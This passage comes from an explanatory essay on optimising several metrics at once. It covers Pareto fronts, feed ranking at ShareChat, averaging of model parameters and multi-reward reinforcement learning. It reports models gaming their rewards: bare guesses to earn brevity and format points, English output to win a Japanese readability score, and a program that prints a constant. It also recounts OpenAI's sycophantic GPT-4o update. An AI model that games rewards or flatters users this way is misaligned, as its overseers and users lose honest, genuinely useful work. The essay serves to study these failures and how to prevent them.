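Trying every weight in a weighted sum and recording the winners can miss part of the front. Suppose the platform has A, B, C and a new item F, a celebrity interview with an E of 8 and an S of 5. Nothing dominates F, since A has a lower S and B and C have a lower E. If E has weight w and S has weight 1 − w, F scores 5 + 3w. It beats A (3 + 7w) only if w is below 0.5, and it beats B (always 7) only if w is above 0.67, so no weight selects F.

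On a graph of S against E, the straight line from A to B passes above F. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes such dents as concave regions of the front, and recommends *Chebyshev scalarisation* for reaching them. This method starts from an ideal point that combines the best available value on each metric, here an E of 10 and an S of 9. It multiplies each item's shortfall on each metric by a weight, keeps only the larger result, and selects the item for which that result is smallest. With a weight of 2 on engagement and 1 on the survey prediction, F wins:

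| Item | Weighted shortfall on E | Weighted shortfall on S | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| F | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A threshold can also select F. If every item must have an S of at least 5, F is the most engaging item that qualifies.

A feed rarely needs either method. If the platform shows A a third of the time and B the rest, it averages 8 on E and 5.67 on S, which is better than showing F every time. Because a feed makes millions of choices, a weighted sum can reach or come close to almost any average worth having. The gap matters more when a team has to choose a single option, such as one trained model. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the gap as a reason not to train tool-using language models on a fixed weighted sum.

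The choice of a point on the front matters only if the metrics conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used Chebyshev scalarisation to improve the software around a language model. On one benchmark, the front contained two versions in the early rounds, and by the last round a single version was best on both objectives.

### The front of the proxies and the front of the goal

Discarding dominated options can remove a better option, even though nobody who cares about the metrics could want a dominated one. D, the quiz built to win good survey answers, has an E of 8 and an S of 8, so it dominates B, the friend's update, which has 7 on each. Adding D removes B from the front, although B's true value is 7 and D's is 3. F drops off too, leaving A, C and D.

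C is still on the front with a true value of 8, so a careful chooser could still do well. If the makers of the quiz then raised its S to 9, the quiz would dominate C as well. Only the outrage clip and the quiz would remain on the front, and neither would give the user a true value above 3.

A metric that tracked V would bring the good options, B and C, back to the front. *Dynamic Multi-Objectives Optimization with a Changing Number of Objectives* (2016) proves that adding an objective never removes an option from the front, except for options that were previously tied. The bad options, A and D, would therefore stay too, and someone would still have to reject them.

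A Pareto front computed from proxies can be wrong even if nobody is gaming them. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studied decisions that trade profit against welfare using predictions of both. It proved that the best trade-offs available from the predictions are never better than those available from the true values. One test involved harvesting profitable abalone, a shellfish, while sparing the young ones. A model trained on only 33 animals still gave a meaningful trade-off, but with 16, the welfare predictions were so poor that giving them any weight reduced welfare.

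*Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) proves a related result about limited data. Some options on the measured front may be close to the true front on only some of the objectives, and the paper leaves open how to identify them. More data reduces these errors, but it helps less against the quiz, because the quiz's makers will look for whatever errors remain.

### Choosing by committee

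Competition organisers have to name a winner, so they can't stop at a Pareto front. Chia and colleagues ran EvalRS 2022, in which 50 teams built song recommenders. The organisers measured accuracy, fairness between groups of users, and behaviour such as whether a wrong recommendation was at least similar to the right one.

In the first stage, the competition's organisers averaged the results. For the second, they rescaled each metric so that their own baseline scored 0 and the best first-stage entry scored 1, then took a weighted average that slightly favoured fairness and behaviour over accuracy. Chia and colleagues now consider this scoring the competition's main weakness, because it mixed up a metric's scale with its importance.

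Suppose the best first-stage entry beats the baseline by 0.01 on fairness. Every further 0.01 of fairness then earns a full point before weighting. If one team had entered a system that beat the baseline by 0.02, the same improvement would have earned half a point, so a single entry could have halved the value of fairness without anybody deciding that fairness mattered less. A committee that wants accuracy to count twice as much as fairness has to put the two on comparable scales first, and choosing those scales also requires judgement.

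### Ranking weights learned from one overall metric

A company can instead use a further metric to choose the point. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) describes how the social media company ShareChat did this on two short-video platforms, each with more than 160 million monthly users. Its ranking formula combined predictions of nine kinds of behaviour, such as likes and shares. Engineers had previously looked for weights that correlated with retention, then adjusted them by hand over several rounds of experiments.

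The new method had four steps:

1. For three weeks, ShareChat gave 4.5 million users randomly varied weights and recorded what they did.
2. To estimate how a candidate set of weights would perform, the researchers averaged the results of users whose random weights were close to it, correcting for how often such weights came up.
3. They chose the candidate with the highest lower confidence bound, since a candidate with the highest estimate may owe it to luck.
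4. They tested the chosen weights against the existing ones in a two-week A/B test.

Retention was too noisy for the second step. The confidence intervals included increases of up to 300%, which no change in ranking could plausibly cause. The researchers therefore used a "learnt reward", a metric they had fitted to past A/B tests to detect changes in the company's main objective with less data.

The A/B tests gave these 95% confidence intervals for the change in each metric:

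| Metric | Platform A, 6.4 million users | Platform B, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Users who return the next day | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |

The learnt reward rose on both platforms, so the offline estimates had the right sign. The gains were small, but the engineers had already tuned the old weights for retention. But retention itself did not change detectably on platform A. Platform B did better, perhaps because the researchers learned separate weights for each of its feeds or because its users differ.

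ShareChat now had two proxies between its ranking weights and its users' interests. The learnt reward stands in for growth, and growth stands in for whatever users get from the videos. Jeunen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law as their reason for using a lower bound, which guards against results that look good by chance but can't correct a wrong target. Their experiments included no survey of users, so they don't show whether the new point on the front was better for anyone except the company.

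Choosing the overall metric can also involve a Pareto front. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) compares candidate metrics on sensitivity (how readily they detect a change) and directionality (how reliably they move the same way as the long-run objective). ShareChat needed sensitivity, but platform A illustrates the risk that a sensitive metric will move when retention does not.

### Interpolation between trained models

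A platform can change the weights in its ranking formula in an afternoon, but a language model's trade-off is set during training. *One Model for All* (2026) describes standard training as committing the model to a single average preference that the developer chose. Training a separate model for every point on the front would be expensive.

*Rewarded soups* (2023) proposes training only the extremes. Developers start from one pre-trained model and fine-tune a copy on each reward, which gives two sets of parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. They then average the parameters:

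θ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

Anyone can choose λ after training, without further training. Averaging works because both copies started from the same model and have not moved far apart. The claim in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that averaging a large model's parameters isn't possible therefore seems too strong for models like these.

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained models to solve programming problems. The loosest reward required a program to pass only the tests with small inputs, which a slow program can do, and the strictest required it to pass every test. On hard problems, stricter rewards led to fewer programs that ran out of time or memory but more that gave wrong answers. The share of problems solved hardly changed, so the stricter rewards mostly replaced one kind of failure with another.

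Part of that movement could have been unreal, because a program that runs out of time may also contain a bug. When the researchers checked the programs that had timed out, using 100 times the time limit and further review, between 5% and 32% were wrong, but the trade-off remained.

Averaging a loosely trained model with a strictly trained one reproduced the trade-off that had otherwise taken a series of training runs. Zheng and colleagues could also continue the trend past both models by setting λ, the strict model's share of the average, somewhat below 0 or above 1, but at extreme values the models began to produce unusable output. At λ = 2, correct programs ran 1.14 times as fast on the problems that both this model and the strict model solved.

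The steady overall result also hid changes in which problems the models solved. Of the hard problems, 24.4% were solved at every value of λ tested, 28.5% were never solved, and the other 47.2% were solved at some values but not others. Two points on a front can therefore have the same total score but benefit different people.

Interpolation works less precisely for helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model at several weightings of the two qualities, then compared averages of the resulting models with models trained directly at five other weights. They detected no difference in half of the ten comparisons, but at a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness, the averaged model scored well below the directly trained one on helpfulness. On harmlessness, the mean gap from direct training was 1.18 points for averaging and 2.32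 for using the nearest available model. On helpfulness, the two shortcuts were about equally close. The study used only one training run at each weight.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that averaging the parameters of specialised models can miss the Pareto front, even under the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that if the specialised models differ too much, their average can do badly on every objective.

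### What people gain from seeing the trade-off

The best argument for drawing a Pareto front is that it shows how much of one objective must be given up to improve another. Rolf and colleagues estimated a front for 39,817 YouTube videos, basing quality on the predicted probability that a video promotes a debunked conspiracy theory and engagement on its number of views. Starting from maximum engagement, giving up 0.1% of engagement raised average quality by 1.1%. Further along the curve, raising quality by only 0.3% meant giving up 5.2% of engagement. Refusing the first trade is much harder to justify than refusing the second, and nobody can tell from a list of weights which one a company faces.

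Rolf and colleagues calculated the curve from existing view counts without changing anyone's recommendations, so it leaves out any response from users or video makers. Such a curve seems to be what was missing from the public account of Facebook's "bad for the world" test. The test's two versions were two points on a trade-off between visits and objectionable posts, and outsiders could not judge whether an intermediate version would have kept most of the benefit. A front makes a decision open to challenge only if the company shows the front to someone who is free to object.

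A front can also show a conflict that isn't there. When Tsoi and Dönmez trained models on one dataset for helpfulness and truthfulness, every model scored lower on truthfulness than the starting model. Many of the answers were very long and repetitive. Both scores rose with a setting that discouraged repetition. The same reward model did all the scoring, so the answers may have improved, or the reward model may just give repetitive text lower scores. For other pairs, such as helpfulness and correctness, one model improved on both at every weight, and Tsoi and Dönmez call offering users a dial in such cases "a false choice". They also note that a dial for harmlessness can be turned toward harm.

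People choosing a point on a front can debate only the options they see. After the quiz arrives, a committee looking at A, C and D has no reason to ask about B. Shavarani and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to treat a person's preference for a dominated option as a sign of a *hidden objective* that matters to the person but is missing from the optimisation. For example, a person choosing school menus might reject an "optimal" one because of a food group that the model had merged into a general variety score.

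Shavarani and colleagues ask people to rank a few options, check which metrics from a longer list best explain the ranking, and add those metrics to the search. A platform could do the same by including some dominated items, such as B, among those it asks users to compare. But the method can only add metrics already on the list. If users keep preferring B and nothing on the list explains why, the platform learns that a metric is missing, but someone still has to work out what it should measure.

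## Combining rewards when training language models

Parameter averaging trains a separate model on each reward and combines the models afterwards. More often, a laboratory trains one model on a weighted blend of several rewards. Mistakes in the blend can be harder to undo than mistakes in a feed's ranking formula. The formula chooses among items that already exist, so correcting its weights can raise a good item that was ranked too low. Training, however, changes which answers the model writes. Once the model has stopped writing careful solutions, correcting the blend may not bring them back, because the optimiser can only reward answers that the model still produces.

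### Group-relative training

Many recent experiments use *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It handles each question in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often eight.
2. A program or a reward model scores each answer. If there are several rewards, the usual practice is to add them up.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's *advantage*.
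4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one become less likely.

Suppose an answer to a maths problem earns one point for being correct and one for being shorter than 200 tokens. A correct but long answer and a wrong but short one each earn a total of one point. Step 3 uses only the totals, so both get the same advantage.

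Giving brevity a smaller weight separates them when both appear in the same group. But on a hard question, all eight answers may be wrong. If two of them are short, each of those gets a total reward of 1. The group's average is then 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.43, so each short answer has an advantage of 1.73. If brevity is worth 0.1 points instead, the reward, the average and the standard deviation all shrink tenfold, and the advantage is still 1.73. Li and colleagues point out that, because of this rescaling, the smaller weight has no effect on such questions.

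### A rising total and falling accuracy

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each reward during multi-reward training. They used 10,000 maths problems and three rewards, each between 0 and 1. The first was for a correct final answer, and the second was for the required format, a block of reasoning followed by a block with the answer. The third was for length, and it stayed at its maximum up to 2,800 tokens and fell to zero at 3,000, the model's output limit.

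With equal weights on accuracy, format and length, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between training steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together rose from 1.19 to 1.88 out of a possible 2, and the answers became much shorter.

It is odd that they became so short, since an answer of 2,000 tokens earns the full length reward. The likely reason is that a long attempt can run out of space before the model closes the answer block, and it then loses the format and length rewards and probably the accuracy reward too. In an invented example, a careful attempt finishes within the space limit 60% of the time and is then correct 90% of the time, so it earns 0.6 × 2.9 = 1.74 points on average. A quick, well-formatted guess that is right 10% of the time earns 2.1. Two easy rewards can therefore make guessing score higher, even though careful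 work gives more than five times as many correct answers.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. Each figure is an average over three mathematics benchmarks, on a scale of 0 to 100. Two of the rows show earlier methods that also change the reward weights during training.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
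| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| More weight on the lowest reward | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| More weight on the fastest-improving reward | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| Yuan and colleagues' adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Only the last method left the model better at mathematics than before training, yet it has the lowest average of the four. A laboratory that used the average to choose a model would pick one nearly ten points less accurate. The average is also a composite, and it has the same flaw as the training reward because it gives a tidy layout as much weight as a right answer.

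Fixed weights did not always lower accuracy. DeepSeek-Math-7B, which started out weaker and so had less accuracy to lose, improved from 8.49 to 15.87 with fixed weights and to 18.60 with adaptive ones.

### Weights that adapt during training

Yuan and colleagues' method recalculates the weights as training proceeds, using three signals for each reward. In the mathematics experiments they were:

- shortfall: S = softplus(5 × (average of all the rewards − average of this one))
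- volatility: V = 1 + (standard deviation of this reward ÷ its average)
- progress: P = softplus(−5 × recent change in this reward)

Here softplus(x) is log(1 + eˣ), which is near zero when x is very negative and close to x when x is large. The algorithm multiplies the three signals and scales the products so that the three weights add up to 3. A reward therefore gains weight when it lags behind the others, is unstable, or is no longer improving.

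Suppose 20% of answers are correct, 90% have the right format, 90% are short enough, and none of these shares is changing. Accuracy then gets a weight of about 2.73, and the other two get 0.14 each. Compared with giving each a weight of 1, a short, well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.27 points instead of 2, and a correct answer that fails on both format and length earns 2.73 instead of 1.

The gain over fixed weights is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. The gain over the untrained model is less certain. On the largest benchmark, which has 500 problems, accuracy rose only from 86.40 to 86.60. The improvement came from the other two, which have 83 and 30 problems. The researchers tested the model on 32 copies of each of these problems but had it pick its most likely answer every time, so the copies add little information. The gain on the smallest benchmark is about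 two problems. The main results also come from single training runs. The safest conclusion is that adaptive weights prevented the damage that fixed weights caused.

A simpler fix, holding accuracy's weight at twice that of each other reward, reached only 45.92. With those weights, a short, well-formatted wrong answer still received the same total reward as a correct answer that failed on both format and length.

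The same failure appeared when Yuan and colleagues rewarded answers to general questions for correctness and for good citations. In one case the retrieved text contained the answer, a man named Rob Davies, but the model wrote a fluent, properly cited description of the Department of Trade and Industry and never named him. When the rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, all scored by one reward model, they mostly rose together. Adaptive weights made little difference in that case, raising the average from 78.92 to 79.50 on Qwen3-4B.

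The method raised the weight on accuracy because accuracy was lagging. It uses no information about which reward matters most, so it would have raised the weight on format if format had been the hardest to earn. Yuan and colleagues also warn that it does not validate the rewards themselves.

### Normalising each reward separately

Rewards can also be unbalanced because they vary by different amounts. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that in ordinary GRPO, the reward that varies most within a group dominates the advantage. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO calculates a separate advantage for each reward and adds them, which makes both correlations about 0.71.

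They tested this by training models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability measure penalised difficult Japanese words. Under ordinary GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, learned to avoid these words by answering in simple English, which earned a readability score of 0.99 in one example. A separate language model rated the GRPO model's translations better than the untrained model's 35.6% of the time, and the MO-GRPO model's better than the untrained model's 68.8% of the time.

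In a similar test with Chinese, the researchers also tried repairing the reward directly, with a large penalty for any output that wasn't Chinese:

| Llama, English to Chinese | Output not in Chinese | Preferred to the untrained model's |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% |
| GRPO, repaired reward | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO, repaired reward | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Repairing the faulty reward helped ordinary GRPO about as much as the new method of normalising the rewards did. The researchers could make that repair because they had already seen the exploit. The main advantage of normalisation is that it worked without that knowledge.

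When the two rewards conflicted, MO-GRPO barely changed the model. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome. It is safe, but it also means that training achieved very little.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalises each reward separately, then rescales the summed advantages across the training batch. The aim is to keep information that GRPO discards. If a group has two answers and the first earns no reward, GRPO gives the second an advantage of 0.71 whether it earned one reward or two. Separate normalisation gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for two. On a difficult mathematics benchmark, GDPO improved accuracy over GRPO by up to 6.3% for one small model and 2.3% for another, and more answers stayed within the length limit.

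In an independent test of GDPO, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on their own three rewards with fixed equal weights. The model reached an accuracy of 52.54, compared with 37.53 under GRPO. GDPO therefore avoided most of the accuracy loss that GRPO caused, although the untrained model was still more accurate.

### A model of two rewards

Li and colleagues argue that normalisation leaves a deeper problem in place, which is that one reward may be easier to earn than another. They set up a simple model in which a system repeatedly chooses between strategies for answering a question. The primary reward is for correctness, and the secondary one is for something like brevity. One strategy earns nothing, and the other two can be called guessing and working:

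- Guessing always earns the secondary reward, and is correct with probability η.
- Working earns the secondary reward with probability η, and is correct with probability η + (1 − η)ρ.

η measures how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ is the chance that a full attempt succeeds when the two rewards do not come together. If the system simply adds the rewards, guessing earns (1 − η)(1 − ρ) more on average than a full attempt. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, guessing averages 1.1 points and a full attempt averages 1.01, even though guessing is correct 10% of the time and a full attempt is correct 91% of the time.

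The theorem covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives a higher reward for one success than for none. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update eventually makes the system guess every time, whichever strategy it used most at first. In one simulation, it started with a 45% chance of working and a 5% chance of guessing. Working became more common for a while before guessing replaced it, so an early rise in quality doesn't show that a combination of rewards is safe.

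Whether this counts as a failure depends on the goal. If users valued a short answer as much as a correct one, guessing would be the right strategy. If correctness is worth 0.9 to them and brevity 0.1, guessing scores 0.19 and working out the answer scores 0.83. Part of the problem is therefore badly chosen weights, like the 30 points Facebook gave to every significant comment.

A method that only maximised the average total would select working whenever the ratio of brevity's weight to correctness's weight was below ρ. GRPO's rescaling makes a safe weight harder to find. In simulations with ρ = 0.3 and η = 0, the ratio had to be below about 0.21 when the system started out mostly working, and even 0.001 was too high when it started out mostly guessing. Training sets mix easy and hard questions, so a weight that is safe for most of them can still fail on the hardest.

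### Six rules compared

Li and colleagues then trained real models on mathematics, adding one of two secondary rewards to correctness. The first paid for answers under 200 tokens. The second paid whenever the final answer was a negative number, which is true of only about 5% of the correct answers, so it imitates a flaw in a grading program. They compared several ways of combining the rewards:

- *sum*: both rewards count equally
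- *0.9/0.1*: correctness has nine times the weight
- *minimum*: the answer gets the lower of its two rewards, so it must earn both
- *Lagrangian*: the secondary reward has an adjustable weight, which falls once more than half of the answers earn it
- *MO-GRPO*: each reward has its own normalised advantage
- *gating*: the secondary reward counts only if the answer is correct

The figures below are for pass@4, the chance that at least one of four answers to a new problem is correct.

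| Rule | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Sum | 0.220 | 0.041 | 0.138 | 0.026 |
| 0.9/0.1 | 0.213 | 0.616 | 0.202 | 0.040 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 0.051 | 0.142 | 0.387 |
| Lagrangian | 0.222 | 0.040 | 0.140 | 0.035 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 0.021 | 0.151 | 0.033 |
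| Gating | 0.581 | 0.632 | 0.453 | 0.494 |

(The columns refer to Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters.)

When trained on a sum of rewards that included one for brevity, the models learned to reply with just a guess. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the smaller model replied only "1"; the correct answer is 4.

The 0.9/0.1 weights worked in one of four cases, the larger model with the negative-answer reward. They failed on the smaller model with the same reward, and on both models with the brevity reward. The researchers also tried weights between 10% and 50% for the negative-answer reward on the smaller model. It collapsed at every weight, though later at the smaller ones.

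Taking the minimum of the rewards gives nothing for a wrong answer, but it also gives nothing for a correct answer longer than 200 tokens. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for working through a problem that needs more than that. A bare guess is right often enough to be the easiest way to earn a reward.

The Lagrangian result shows why mistakes in training can be hard to reverse. Once short answers were common, the secondary weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, but the model didn't recover even when training on correctness alone. By then nearly all its answers were guesses of about nine tokens, so there were few or no worked solutions left to reward. The run tested only one design, which required enough answers to be short. Li and colleagues report no run that instead required enough answers to be correct and maximised brevity within that limit.

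MO-GRPO's collapse is harder to reconcile with Ichihara and colleagues' results. The two experiments probably test different imbalances. In the translation task, one reward varied more than the other, which normalisation corrects. In the experiment where MO-GRPO collapsed, brevity had the advantage because the model could learn to earn that reward every time, and normalisation doesn't change how hard a problem is to solve. Li and colleagues' theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, which kept the better strategy in some of their simulations, so the case against it rests on the training runs.

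Liu and colleagues had similarly found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, a model often concentrates on the easier one whatever weights the designer assigns. They recommend giving the easier reward only when the harder one has reached a threshold.

### How gating works

With the settings that Li and colleagues used, an answer earns:

- 0 if it is wrong, however short it is
- 0.5 if it is correct but long
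- 1 if it is correct and short

A short guess therefore earns no extra reward for being short, while a model that can already solve a problem is rewarded for solving it more briefly. In the two-reward model, this change reverses the theorem, and GRPO now leads the policy to work through the problem every time, from any starting point, as long as working sometimes succeeds where guessing would fail.

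In the experiment with Qwen3-4B and brevity, gating shortened the average answer from 310 tokens to 175 and lowered pass@4 from 0.634 to 0.581. The other rules produced answers of about nine tokens. Changing the size of the bonus for short correct answers made little difference.

The 44% cut in length was partly misleading, however, because some of it came from wrong answers getting shorter. When Li and colleagues trained the model on correctness alone, about 8% of its answers were both short and wrong. Under gating, the share was 37%. These answers earned no reward, so the model had presumably learned to be brief on problems it could solve and then applied the same brevity to problems it couldn't.

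Gating also requires someone to decide which reward is primary. Li and colleagues propose an automatic test that trains the model briefly on each reward alone and selects the one that changes its behaviour least. They reason that a shortcut usually looks very different from anything the model wrote before. The test selected correctness every time, and training on the secondary reward changed the model 2.8 to 23 times as much. But a reward that the model already earns on every answer would cause no change, so the test would select it and the gate would let every answer through. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in behaviour doesn't guarantee that a reward matches the goal. For mathematics, most designers could identify the primary reward without a test.

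### How far these results reach

The untrained Qwen3-4B scored only 0.076 because the experiment cut answers off at 512 tokens and most of its answers were longer. Training on the sum with the brevity reward improved on that score and did badly only compared with the 0.634 from training on correctness.

The programming experiments avoid this problem because their limit was 4,096 tokens. Li and colleagues rewarded programs for passing every test and for running in under 60 milliseconds. Before training, Qwen3-4B had a pass@4 of 0.459. Training on the sum of the two rewards reduced this to 0.350, while gating raised it to 0.595, about the same as training on correctness alone. One model trained on the sum wrote a program that printed a constant without reading its input.

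Gating had less of an advantage in some other settings. With a brevity reward on two Llama models, the Lagrangian rule kept single-answer accuracy above 0.6. Gating reached 0.657 and 0.627, and training on correctness alone reached 0.766 on both. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the sum with brevity ended at 0.579, compared with 0.663 for gating. With the negative-answer reward, the sum on the same model would have looked safe halfway through, because it stayed within about 2% of the correctness-only run for most of training before falling to 0.044.

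The secondary rewards were also artificial. Both were all-or-nothing signals that a model could earn every time without solving anything, and one was a deliberate flaw. The results may not carry over to gentler rewards that designers might use to get shorter answers, such as a small penalty that grows with length. The theorem covers only two all-or-nothing rewards. One experiment used three, for correctness, brevity and negative answers, and Qwen3-4B's single-answer accuracy was 0.018 with the sum and 0.452 with gating.

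Gating reduced the loss in Li and colleagues' tests, but its most important limit is that it depends on an accurate primary reward. Passing the primary check unlocks every other reward, so gating shifts the incentive to exploit errors onto that check. In the mathematics runs, a program compared each final answer with the known solution, so persuasive wording could not get a wrong answer accepted. A gate that relied on a language model like the judge in Wang's worst pairing, which came to accept nearly every solution, would give the secondary rewards to almost every wrong answer.

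### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Many tasks, such as conversation, have no answer key. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were aimed at pleasing users at the expense of honesty or the users' interests. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

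OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that users' ratings can favour more agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse.

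Before the launch, OpenAI's usual evaluations looked good, and so did A/B tests with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch evaluation for sycophancy and went ahead. The A/B tests were unlikely to correct the new reward because they also relied partly on users' ratings. If people approve of flattery, a reward and a test that both measure approval will both favor a flattering model.

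This is a company's explanation of its own failure, and it is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. OpenAI made several changes at once and published neither the weights nor a comparison with a model trained without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. But the case shows that the problem isn't limited to artificial rewards. The ratings were reasonable to add, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

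Gating would have been difficult to apply here. OpenAI would have needed a rule for when an answer was good enough for its rating to count, and a flattering answer can also be accurate and useful. Unless the primary reward marked sycophantic answers as failures, they would have passed the gate and received the extra reward for being liked. One of the changes OpenAI announced was a stricter guardrail, under which problems with a model's behaviour would be grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B tests looked good.

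## The argument that a composite is only another proxy

A sceptic could reply that OpenAI's stricter guardrail is one more metric, and that a model will eventually get around it as well. In its general form, this objection covers every remedy described so far:

1. Anything that acts on several metrics has to choose between options, so it behaves as if it had one score.
2. That score leaves out or mismeasures part of the goal.
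3. A strong enough optimiser will find the gap between the score and the goal.
4. Adding metrics therefore doesn't solve the problem.

If the argument is sound, it applies to two hundred metrics as much as to two.

### Whether several metrics always amount to one score

In 2001 the economist Michael Jensen argued that nobody can maximise in more than one dimension at once, so an organisation needs a single objective to act purposefully. A manager told to raise profits, wages and customer satisfaction doesn't know what to do when these goals conflict. Jensen was criticising stakeholder theory, which holds that managers should consider employees, customers and communities as well as investors. He complained that its advocates refused to specify the trade-offs.

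Jensen chose the firm's long-run market value as the single objective. That choice needs a separate argument, because a weighted sum of profits and wages would also be a single objective. His argument assumes that there are no monopolies and no *externalities* (costs or benefits to people outside a transaction).

His logic is hard to dispute when the list of options is fixed. Anyone who can rank the options consistently can number them by rank, and those numbers are a single score, however many metrics went into the ranking.

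A strict priority order looks like an exception. Suppose a platform always picks the item with the higher survey prediction S and uses engagement E only to break ties. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) points out that a scalar (a single number) can't represent this order. If S and E can take any value in a range, each value of S needs its own interval of scores to leave room for items with different E. These intervals can't overlap, and each contains at least one fraction. But there are more possible values of S than fractions, so there can't be a separate interval for every value of S.

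This exception disappears once a computer rounds the numbers. If both predictions run from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01, the score 1,001 × S + E produces the same order. Like gating, a priority order offers no protection when its first metric is the faulty one.

Guardrails are a more genuine exception. Suppose a feed has three versions, and from each version to the next, E rises by one point and S falls by 0.4. A guardrail that lets S fall by up to half a point would allow a team to replace the first version with the second, and later the second with the third. It would block a direct move from the first to the third, because S would fall by 0.8. No single score could produce these decisions, because a score that rises at both steps also rises overall. But approving each step separately lets small losses in S accumulate over many launches, so this difference is not an advantage.

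*Maximization, Incomparability, and Managerial Choice* (2007) replies to Jensen that managers can maximise market value and still respect other considerations. It proposes constraints, priorities and "clumpy" values, which sort options into coarse grades instead of ranking them finely. A system can also leave some options unranked and pass them to a person, as Pareto methods do. That person still has to pick one, but can use knowledge that isn't in any of the metrics, such as having taken the quiz and found it worthless.

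### The dispute over scalar rewards

Researchers in reinforcement learning have had a similar dispute. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that minimises its hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them and remember where they are. Each reward is a single number, which the paper says can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

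The hypothesis is about which abilities emerge, so it could be true even if no reward captured what people want. Silver and colleagues distinguish it from the older *reward hypothesis*, the conjecture that rewards can represent all goals. They also suggest that many different rewards would produce similar abilities. If so, an optimiser trained on a faulty composite could be just as capable as one trained on a correct composite, which makes the sceptic's third claim more worrying.

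Vamplew and colleagues object to combining objectives into one number before the system learns. Weighted sums can miss good compromises, as the celebrity interview in the Pareto example showed. Only a system that receives each reward separately, rather than just the total, can also learn about objectives that currently have little weight and adapt quickly when priorities change.

Separate rewards also make mistakes easier to diagnose. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which people review what the system did and choose the appropriate repair:

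- If the trade-off was wrong, they select a different policy from those the system has already learned.
- If the system misjudged the consequences, they train it further.
- If an objective was missing, they add it and change the system itself.

The system can also defer to people when it is unsure which trade-off they would want. In one of the paper's examples, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If no responsible person is available, the system can try to shut down safely.

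Vamplew and colleagues would still have to choose a utility function or some other rule for making trade-offs, and the deployed system would act on that rule. The advantage is that people could change the rule later. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail with a superintelligent system, which might deceive its overseers or reason in ways they can't follow.

The sceptic's first claim is therefore roughly right about a single decision, but wrong if it implies that the score cannot be changed once people find its faults.

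### When a proxy is safe to optimise

The second claim follows from the definition of the goal, but an inaccurate score does harm only if it ranks options wrongly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies what conditions would rule out such errors in ranking.

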